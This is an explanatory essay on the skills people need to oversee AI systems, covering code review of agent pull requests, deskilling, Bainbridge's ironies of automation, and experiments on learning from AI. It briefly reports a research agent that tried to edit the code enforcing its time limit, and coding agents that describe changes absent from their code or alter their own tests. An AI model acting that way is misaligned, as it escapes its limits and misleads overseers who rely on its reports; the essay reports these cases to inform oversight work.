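# How AI Tools Change the Skills People Need to Oversee AI Systems

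## What must a person be able to do to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight of AI means making people, called overseers, responsible for an AI system's work and giving them a way to correct or stop it. For example, radiologists check the scans that diagnostic software flags, and engineers review the code that AI agents write. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk.

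More and more of the people who oversee AI systems use AI tools to do it, and many are also learning their profession with such tools. The tools could make them better judges if they show them things they would never have found otherwise, or worse judges if they take over the work through which people used to learn to judge. Telling which is happening requires some idea of what overseeing an AI system involves.

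### Steering, monitoring and auditing

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. They judge it by whether it makes harms less likely or less severe. A reviewer who approves everything therefore contributes nothing, even if oversight is their formal role. The least demanding form of effective oversight is handover, where a person takes charge once the system fails. Error detection is harder because the person has to notice that an output is wrong. The most demanding form, which the researchers call synergy, requires the overseer to overrule wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, ideally so well that the person and system together do better than either would alone.

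Oversight can also be divided by when it happens. Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory as it tested AI agents. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they use "steering" for setting an agent's task and limits before it runs, "monitoring" for watching it run, and "auditing" for reconstructing afterwards what it did. Intervention is pausing, stopping or undoing the agent's work, and it can follow from monitoring or auditing.

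Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads the code, edits six files, runs the tests, which pass, and opens a pull request, a proposed change made up of the altered lines (the "diff") and a description of them. The fix ignores any charge that has the same customer and amount as another charge in the previous ten minutes. This stops the double charges, but if a customer deliberately places the same order twice within ten minutes, the shop sends the second order without charging for it.

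The engineer could probably have prevented the bad fix by steering, that is, by telling the agent to recognise repeat charges by order number. But she would have had to foresee the problem, and Passi and Singh point out that an overseer who spells out every such detail loses most of the benefit of delegating. Monitoring can involve more text than most engineers will read as it scrolls past. In one experiment Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

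Oversight therefore depends mostly on the audit, which here means reviewing the pull request. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises repository studies that found that many agent-written pull requests get no human review, and that the people involved often guide the agent instead of inspecting its code.

### What the engineer has to know

The engineer needs to know both how payments work and how this shop's code works. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven things a reviewer may need, including the reason for the change, the alternatives, the other code it affects and the evidence that it works. The paper also examines how many of these a reviewer could get from the agent's trajectory, the log of everything it read, ran and abandoned. The log is enough to establish where the change came from, and it helps with most of the other needs,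 but it doesn't supply specialist expertise. For example, the engineer couldn't learn from the log that some customers reorder the same item within ten minutes. She would have to know that already or know whom to ask.

An engineer who oversees AI agents also needs to know how they fail. A human colleague rarely describes work that he has not done, but among 23,247 agent-written pull requests that Estes and colleagues discuss, the most common mismatch between description and code was a "phantom change", a described change that isn't in the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that serious mismatches are rare, at 1.7%, and suggests quick checks that take almost no skill, such as checking that the diff isn't empty and that the description isn't suspiciously short for the amount of code. Passing tests are harder to judge because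 the agent may have written the test itself or changed it between runs, so the engineer has to find out who wrote a test before she gives it any weight. She is also unlikely to look for an agent tampering with its own limits if she has never seen one do it. Passi and Singh recall a research agent from Sakana AI that ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code that set the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

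Subject experts can be quite lost without this second kind of knowledge. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 student answers that an AI had already graded, and 20 minutes to check the grades. That is about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every one anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was strong and weak and then hunt for points it had wrongly awarded. (These are their own impressions of what worked.)

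A person overseeing an AI system must also know the current state of the work, such as which version of the payment code is live, whether a colleague has already half-fixed the bug, and whether the tests ran after the agent's last edit or only before it. These facts change from day to day, so past training can't supply them.

Overseers need more than knowledge. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and others. The overseer needs enough understanding, the power to intervene, self-control (which an exhausted reviewer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. An engineer who can see the flaw but has no right to block the change is there to absorb the blame, a position Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone," borrowing the phrase from the researcher Madeleine Elish.

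### Four ways to miss the same bug

The engineer may have her own AI tool for the review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an AI agent that goes through every changed line, flags likely defects and answers the reviewer's questions about them. If she catches the payment bug because the tool flagged it, she has shown assisted judgement, which is what a person can do while the AI is present. This is poor evidence of unaided skill, which is what the same person can do on new cases without the AI. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, warns that good performance with AI may conceal worse performance once it is withdrawn.

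Unaided skill may not always matter. Surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard never learned to do the same operations without it, and *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reports the view that they don't need to. Pocket calculators have made people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) considers that loss tolerable because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm, but argues that language models don't yet offer the same protection. Overseers face a further difficulty because they are most needed when the AI is wrong, and a reviewing tool built on a similar model could easily miss the same errors.

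Suppose she approves the faulty change. Her approval could have at least four explanations, and a test with the AI switched off helps to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What has happened | On a similar bug, with no AI present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deskilling | She once had the skill and lost it through lack of practice | She misses it, but some years ago she would have found it |
| Never-skilling | AI did this work from the start of her career, so she never acquired the skill | She misses it, and always would have |
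| Over-reliance | She accepted the agent's answer although she could have judged better alone | She finds it |
| Inattention | It was the fortieth approval of the afternoon | She finds it when fresh and misses it when tired |

The remedy for deskilling is to resume practice. Some engineers at the AI company Anthropic already choose to do this by occasionally working without AI on a task they know it could handle. *AI as Teammate* considers deskilling the simplest of the skill failures to fix, at least in principle, and the easiest to notice, because performance can be compared with an earlier standard.

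With never-skilling, the engineer has no earlier skill to refresh, so she needs teaching. That probably means doing the work under a human supervisor before delegating it. Her employer may not realise this, because her scores have never dropped. *AI as Teammate* notes that nobody has yet shown never-skilling directly in medical trainees; so far people infer the risk from other fields. (The review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses an earlier name for it, "upskilling inhibition".) A learner can also pick up the AI's mistakes as if they were knowledge, which Greengrass and others call mis-skilling. She then has to unlearn those mistakes as well.

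The over-reliant engineer already knows how to code, so a coding course would do little for her. She has to change how she uses the agent's answer. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews evidence that people accept wrong outputs more readily when their individual accountability is low, and that active verification can reduce the problem. Estes and colleagues would give reviewers a short summary that separates the agent's claims from its recorded test results.

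Skill and good intentions do not prevent inattention. Vigilance experiments going back to the 1940s found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms help, and shorter sessions with fewer items presumably do too.

The four overlap. Over-reliance today can become deskilling later, because even if each act of delegation is sensible on its own, people lose practice over a few years of delegating.

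### Does an overseer have to be able to do the work?

Many people would say that overseers don't need to be able to do the work themselves, because checking is often easier than doing. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. Much ordinary work is somewhat like this. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them, and they tended to delegate what they could easily verify. One called the company's model, Claude, "absolutely amazing" wherever checking takes little effort compared with creating. Another, who normally works on the parts of software that users don't see, used it to build a complex user interface that he said he could not have built himself, and the designers were impressed. People can see whether an interface looks right and responds to clicks without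 knowing how to program one.

The opposing view is that recognising a subtle error takes the same expertise as avoiding it. A security engineer in the same interviews described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a gifted junior might suggest, and only an experienced person would have seen the danger. *AI as Teammate* argues more generally that students let plausible errors through because they don't yet have the knowledge to spot them. Review also seems to take considerable effort in practice. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code, though this doesn't tell us how long the reviewers would have taken to write the code themselves. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed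 people over three waves of surveys. In the last wave, their confidence in solving complex problems alone was 63.6%, and their confidence in verifying an AI's answer was 59.1%. If checking were generally easier, one would expect the reverse, but these figures measure confidence, and people often misjudge their own abilities.

The laboratory that Passi and Singh visited offers evidence for both sides. One task was to classify the leg movements of walking fruit flies. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher plotted their movements as two curves and checked whether one rose as the other fell. If not, something earlier in the analysis was wrong. Anyone could learn this check in a minute. But the same plot can look plausible when every label is off by one video frame, an error that arises because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. In a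 different task, the agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used the speed of a single fly instead, and its answer fell within the permitted margin only because that fly happened to be typical. Someone who checked only the number would have accepted it, but the researchers caught the mistake because they knew how the calculation should be done.

Oversight seems to depend on whether someone can write down in advance everything a good answer must satisfy. In the online shop, "nobody pays twice for one order" is easy to test. "Nobody's real second order goes unpaid" is just as easy to test, once someone has thought of it. Thinking of it takes expertise, but not quite the same expertise as writing the payment code. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, expect more and more professionals to be answerable for work they could not have done themselves.

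They also point out that people have usually acquired that sort of judgement by doing the work in junior jobs, which AI is eroding. One of Anthropic's senior engineers made a similar point. He said he mostly uses AI where he already knows what the answer should look like, and he knows because he learned programming "the hard way". On this view, an overseer may well need to have done the work before, though she may not need to be able to do it now.

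### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of this worry is four decades old and concerns industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, started from the engineer's hope that automation will remove the unreliable human from the system, and argued that it makes the human's part harder. The steps are roughly these:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
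2. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting in a few smooth actions, where a novice overshoots back and forth. After a long spell of mere watching, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a novice.
3. Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People retrieve such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute.
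4. A sound decision also depends on knowing what the plant is doing right now. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. In an emergency there is no such half hour.
5. Takeovers happen when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

Automation therefore takes away the practice that operators need to take over when it fails. Restricting the operator to monitoring doesn't solve the problem. People can't stay vigilant long enough to watch for rare faults by eye, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. The company also installed the computer because it makes these decisions better and faster than a person, which leaves the operator with what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator can't check each decision as it happens,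 only whether the decisions seem broadly acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it wasn't good enough to make the decisions.

She also saw that the problem might appear late. The operators of 1983 had once run their plants by hand and still relied on those skills, but later generations could not be expected to have them. In today's terms, deskilling, where people lose skills they once had, comes before never-skilling, where people never acquire them. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience in their ordinary work.

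Some of this applies less strongly to the engineer and her pull request. A pull request can wait, and rejecting it does little harm, so the fourth step is much weaker here. The second step has held up less well even in aviation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises research which found that pilots' hand skills largely survive automation, while their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures decline. Code review has no manual part and relies almost entirely on the abilities that decline. The third step applies directly. Anthropic's own report describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. Its staff disagreed about how much this matters. One worried more about losing the ability to supervise the AI than about losing the ability to work without it, while another was sure his old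 skills would come back if he needed them. They were answering their employer, not anonymously, about models that are now well over a year old.

Bainbridge suggested remedies such as having operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators. Simulator training should teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Remedies can also backfire. Bainbridge's example was drilling operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes up this theme and extends her idea of irony to training, procedures and design.

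She also proposed that if a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Anyone who builds an AI system today faces the same choice, which raises the question of how much overseers' limits influence which systems people train, build and deploy. Her argument also leaves open how much unaided skill professionals lose when they work with AI every day, and whether they can keep enough of it. It is mostly about automation that takes practice away and gives the operator little in return. An AI tool might also teach, so the first question is what overseers can learn from AI that they could not have learned without it.

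## Can people learn from AI what they could not have learned without it?

An AI-taught skill is one that people acquired only because an AI discovered or demonstrated it, and that they can use without the AI. Most learning with AI doesn't qualify. A student who learns calculus from a chatbot could have learned it from a textbook. If the student can solve the problems only while the chatbot is open, they haven't acquired the skill at all. To show that a skill is AI-taught, researchers need to show that people who try to learn it without AI mostly fail, and that those who learn it with AI can still use it once the AI is taken away. This is very hard to do in a real profession, where everyone reads the same journals and uses the same software. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) used an artificial game instead in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies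 in human culture*.

### A game in which players must lose first

Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 points joined by links. Each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and players could see only the links leading out of points they had already visited. They could reach the 400-point links only by taking at least three losses of 50. A player who took those losses in the first three moves and then collected 400 points seven times scored 2,650, while the obvious strategy of going back and forth between two points joined by 200-point links scored at most 2,000.

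The researchers recruited 1,155 people online and sorted them into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, small neural networks that had learned by trial and error over 20,000 practice games in about five minutes. The people in the first generation practised alone on six of the game's networks. People in later generations practised on two, then saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. On each of four networks, they watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried the network alone. Finally they played four new networks, and recordings of those games became the lessons for the next generation. The people knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

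In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 found the winning strategy, and four others then learned it. In the mixed populations, people picked it up from the machines every time, and in 9 of the 15 they still had it in the last generation. By then they were learning from people who had learned from people who had learned from people who had watched a machine. (A population counted as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so "still had it" means at least one player in eight.)

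Many of them also understood what they were doing. After watching a demonstrator, 39.8% of the people in the later generations of the mixed populations described a strategy of deliberately accepting losses, compared with 1.9% in the human-only populations. Before watching, the figure was below 3% in both. Nobody passed these descriptions on, so people had to put into words a strategy they had seen only as a series of moves. One of them began, "Take a loss for the first three moves". Someone who never learned the strategy wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all". Seven of the 120 people in the first generation of the human-only populations wrote down something like the strategy, mostly in vague terms, but none of them turned it into a winning score.

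People in mixed populations outscored those in human-only populations by about 405 points in the generation that learned directly from machines, and by about 229 points three generations later. The gap narrowed partly because the human-only populations improved. Each generation lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers did not retest anyone a week later. The experiment therefore shows that a group can preserve a machine's discovery by passing it along, but not how long one person remembers it.

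People may not have needed a machine to find the strategy. The machines had no special knowledge of the game, but they had thousands of tries and did not avoid losing points. Brinkmann and colleagues compared people's practice games with games of random moves, and random play reached the 400-point region in 924 of about 3,090 games, while people reached it in 192. More practice might not have helped much, because people in the first generation avoided losses more and more over their six practice games. But another person could have helped them find the strategy by telling them to try losing on purpose. And a discovery that is rare in a laboratory, where one person in 600 makes it in a quarter of an hour, would be common in a profession of 100,000 people who work for decades. A skill that a real profession could learn only from AI would have to be harder to find than this one, but still possible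 for people to learn.

### Hard to find, easy to learn, visibly better

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery changes how people solve problems only if it meets three conditions. People must be unlikely to make the discovery themselves. They must be able to learn it and pass it on. It must also be visibly better than what they already do, so that they choose to copy it.

The researchers found it difficult to satisfy all three at once when they designed the game. In an early pilot, people couldn't repeat the winning strategy even after watching it. When the researchers also gave it to them in writing, 4 out of 10 could. Most people could learn the strategy in a simpler version, but some found it without help. A few had worked backwards from the big rewards because they could see the whole network, so the researchers hid the unexplored parts. After ten rounds of pilots,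 they had a game that people failed to solve alone but could be taught, though even in the last round only 9 of 20 people copied the strategy without error. They also threw out the roughly 9% of networks in which avoiding losses would have been the better strategy. These choices are legitimate if the aim is to show that AI-taught skills can exist, but we can't use the experiment to estimate how common such skills are, because the researchers built the game to contain one.

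They simulated what happens when a condition fails. The simulation had 20 generations of 20 players, with five machines in the first generation, and a better and a worse strategy to find. Suppose each attempt at the better strategy has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it. The probability of finding it in $k$ such attempts is then $1-(1-0.001)^k$. A simulated person makes ten attempts, about 1% of them at the better strategy, so $k$ is nearly always zero and the chance of success is about one in 10,000. Even 400 such people, spread over 20 generations, would find the strategy only about 4% of the time. A machine that makes 10,000 attempts, half of them at the better strategy, finds it with a probability above 99%. A machine with the same habits and as few attempts as a person adds almost nothing to the group's chance of finding it.

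When the better strategy is hard to copy, it dies out once the machines are removed, however good it is. It also tends to die out when scores are noisy or learners give them little weight, because learners then choose the wrong teachers. Choosing well matters much less if machines are present in every generation, since learners can always learn the strategy directly from a machine. Such a population performs well, but this doesn't show that it could do so without machines.

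A visible advantage is probably the hardest condition to meet in oversight. In the game, everyone saw accurate scores, and 86.7% of learners chose the best player on offer. In the generation after the machines, 90% chose a machine. An engineer who reviews an AI agent's code has no such scores. If she learned a better way to find payment bugs, her colleagues might not notice for months, because few companies count the bugs each reviewer misses.

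### Discoveries that people have not learned

Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, as an example of a discovery that people haven't been able to learn. AlphaFold predicts these shapes far better than any person. Biologists can use its predictions, but they haven't gained a new intuition for how proteins fold, whereas Go players arguably did gain one for Go. The researchers call the discovery unlearnable at present, but this is their judgement, since they didn't try to teach it to anyone. It is hard to establish that people can't learn something, because those who fail may have been taught poorly.

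In another case, researchers did try to teach people what a network had learned. Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Human Perception*, trained a neural network to tell a person's sex from an X-ray of the left hand, which radiologists had thought impossible to do reliably by eye. The network was right on 95.9% of 1,531 test images. Two radiologists then judged 50 images that the network had classified correctly with full confidence. One, with 15 years' experience, scored 58%, and the other, still in training, scored 46%. They then studied labelled X-rays, 70 for one and 120 for the other, and heat maps showing which areas most influenced the network's answers. They compared notes but found no consistent pattern, and when they took the test again they scored 58% and 42%.

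Two people and a few dozen pictures are too little evidence to conclude much about human limits. A heat map is also a weak way to teach, because it shows where the network found something but not what it found. An earlier method that Yune and colleagues describe gets 91% accuracy on adult hands from eight bone measurements. So people could already do most of this task for adults with a ruler and a formula, but they couldn't see the difference by eye, even when a heat map showed them where to look.

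### Teaching eye doctors something new

A group in Vancouver had more success with a very similar problem. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but ophthalmologists can't. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used visualisations such as the network's heat maps as a source of ideas, rather than just showing them to people, and wrote down 14 specific ways in which male and female retinas might differ. Nine of the 14 differences were significant in a fresh set of photographs, and five of those nine held up in another fresh set. On average, male retinas have a greater total length of blood vessels, more branches and more branching points. Vessels also cover more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc, where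 the optic nerve leaves the eye, is darker.

Measuring twice matters because if you test many differences at the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 will appear significant by luck. The measurements also turned a vague impression of which areas the network relied on into a list that somebody could teach.

The team then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance and no better than the non-experts. According to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, where the senior researcher works, both groups improved from 50% to about 66% correct after learning about the features. The paper's abstract reports a very large improvement for the ophthalmologists (d = 2.63, meaning 2.63 standard deviations). If the non-experts did equally well, the ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage on this task, as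 one would expect if the features were new to them.

It is less clear that the features alone explain the 66% accuracy. In a preprint of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), the five differences between the sexes are small, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. Someone who judged by the largest difference alone would be right about 56% of the time. Combining all five perfectly would raise that to about 61%, and that assumes the five are unrelated, although vessel length and the number of branches surely go together. 66% is therefore surprisingly good. Perhaps the test photographs were clearer than average, or people picked up other cues during training. A comparison group that practised on photographs labelled "male" and "female", without the list of features, would show how much the AI's discovery contributed. The 66% also comes from a test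 block that followed the training, so it doesn't measure how long people retained what they learned.

People may have needed AI only to learn that there were differences to find. Delavari and colleagues describe a study by Yamashita and others, who had heard that networks could do the task and looked for the differences with conventional measurements. They tried about 40, and a statistical formula that combined the useful ones was right 77.9% of the time. They didn't correct for having tested so many, so some of the differences may be flukes. Although they chose what to measure without help from an AI, ophthalmologists had been examining retinas for well over a century without making that search, until the networks' success gave them a reason to.

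A score of 66% is low for an overseer. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* lists a network trained on nearly 1.8 million images that has an AUC of 0.97, which means that it ranks a male and a female eye correctly about 97% of the time. When such a network and a trained ophthalmologist disagree, the network is usually right. The ophthalmologists gained a new skill, but it doesn't let them correct the system they learned it from. The skill also has little clinical use, since doctors know their patients' sex. The researchers chose sex because nearly every collection of medical images records it. They hope the same method will find signs of disease, which would be much more useful to learn.

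### Go after AlphaGo

The best-known examples of people learning from machines come from board games. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it as an example of machine knowledge that humans lacked. Brinkmann and colleagues cite 2023 work by Shin and others that found the program's innovations significantly improved people's own play. They also cite Bret Beheim's 2025 study of Go openings, in which the changes are subtler and look less alien when compared with the game's long history.

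If players were already drifting towards some of these openings, AlphaGo may have sped up a change that would have come anyway. This is difficult to know, because no one can observe how professional Go would have developed without AlphaGo. Strong programs also soon became available for home practice, and playing against a strong opponent can improve players even if they learn no new ideas from it.

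Professionals play tournament games without a computer, so the improvement in their play reflects unaided skill, which laboratory results often do not show, although some of it is memorised openings. The improvement is weaker evidence of how well the skill would last without AI, because players have had access to the programs throughout. Go since 2016 resembles the simulated populations that had machines in every generation, rather than the laboratory populations that had to manage without them.

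### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) aimed to run a more controlled test and to find the new ideas without relying on people to recognise them. AlphaZero learned chess purely by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, so for any position it produces a line of play it selects and several it rejects.

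The researchers assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which one can write as a list of numbers $v$. If AlphaZero prefers a line because of some concept, then the concept should be more strongly present at each step of that line than at the same step of a rejected one. They therefore looked for the simplest $v$ that fits:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

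Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at step $t$ of the rejected one. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves.

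This produces many candidates, most of them useless, so they filtered for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they used as a student an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept's positions should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Requiring that the student rarely choose the right move before training removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct $v$ more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on games between grandmasters. That removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

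The pupils were four of the world's best players. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

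| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour leaves a weakness near Black's king, and in one continuation this weakness makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster, who called the move "clever", solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first and two of the four new ones afterwards.

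Of the 13 concepts in the study, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. One concept involved gaining space on the board while a pawn behind, and a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterward. The preprint suggests that this concept may need more examples. It also reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then played a different one, perhaps because they trusted their usual strategies more.

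Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. If the players improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two, and each change is a whole number of puzzles, then an average gain of 0.85 can't have a standard error much below 0.3. The gain may still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin than the paper implies.

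A larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The puzzles all had surprising solutions, so the players may have learned to look for surprising moves in general. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that top players look for such moves anyway. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have settled the question. The researchers made this comparison for the student program, and the specific lessons did work better. They didn't make it for the grandmasters, which is understandable because only four took part.

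The claim that the ideas were new to people also needs qualifying. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what the network represents, although it had never seen a human game. Provoking a pawn weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues don't dispute this, but they think the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas and in the positions where it applies them. That kind of knowledge may be hard to pass on because it has no name. The researchers warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, and the grandmasters learned from examples alone. Many people who learned the network game could state the winning strategy in a sentence, but it isn't clear that a grandmaster could explain these concepts to a student as simply.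 The study also ended too soon to show whether any of the four grandmasters still played this way a month later.

The study counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. This standard is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero is much stronger than the grandmasters. But using it to train overseers would create another problem, because an overseer who had learned only to match an AI's choices would also repeat its mistakes.

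## Does help or teaching from AI widen what an overseer can judge?

AI widens what an overseer can judge only if it helps them reach correct answers they would have missed alone, especially on cases the AI itself gets wrong. It can help during the judgement, by gathering evidence or arguing for an answer, or it can teach the overseer a skill they keep. Help during the judgement is much easier to study because researchers can measure it in an afternoon.

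### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested such help at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether single sentences written by the company's Gemini model were factually accurate. The researchers had trusted answers for all 1,918 sentences. They built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people working without it.

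But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The researchers then tested whether the AI could still help people on sentences where it was less accurate than they were. They compared one unaided group with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's output, with about 72 people in each group.

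| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, not a significant change |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |
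| Verdict and confidence only | Better than unaided | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Verdict only | Better than unaided | No significant change |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the quotations raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. They over-relied on the AI in the strict sense, because they did worse on its mistakes than similar people did alone, even though the interface warned them in several places that its output could be misleading.

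The gain from quotations is plausible, since they give people evidence to weigh rather than a verdict to accept, but the evidence for it isn't very strong. With nine comparisons, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one would reach p = 0.023 by luck. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If unaided people scored 71.3% and 61.5% on the two kinds of sentence, and the AI was right on 60.5% of all the sentences, their overall score should be about 67%, not 69.3%.

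The benefit had also disappeared by the third wave, when the researchers went back to the same pool of people. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.647), and the full output with verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy overall (p = 0.004). Practice therefore seems to have improved accuracy more than any form of assistance did, although some of the rise could have come from weaker raters dropping out. Many participants had practised with the AI's help in the second wave, so the AI may have taught them something, but the experiment wasn't designed to show this. Jain and colleagues suggest building assistants that deliberately teach.

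### Why the AI's mistakes matter most

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks than fact-checking. Its questions came from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long reading passages, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. On the questions where it was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

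This help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9%, on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%. The second gain was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.2 to +12.7 points), so the help may have slightly lowered accuracy on those questions or raised it by a fair amount.

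The questions that the AI got wrong matter more for oversight, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the AI is right on a share $r$ of cases. The overseer makes the final decision, and is right on a share $a$ of the cases the AI got right and a share $b$ of those it got wrong. The overall accuracy is then

$$r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

Without an overseer it would be $r$. The overseer therefore improves on the AI only if

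$$(1-r)\,b > r\,(1-a)$$

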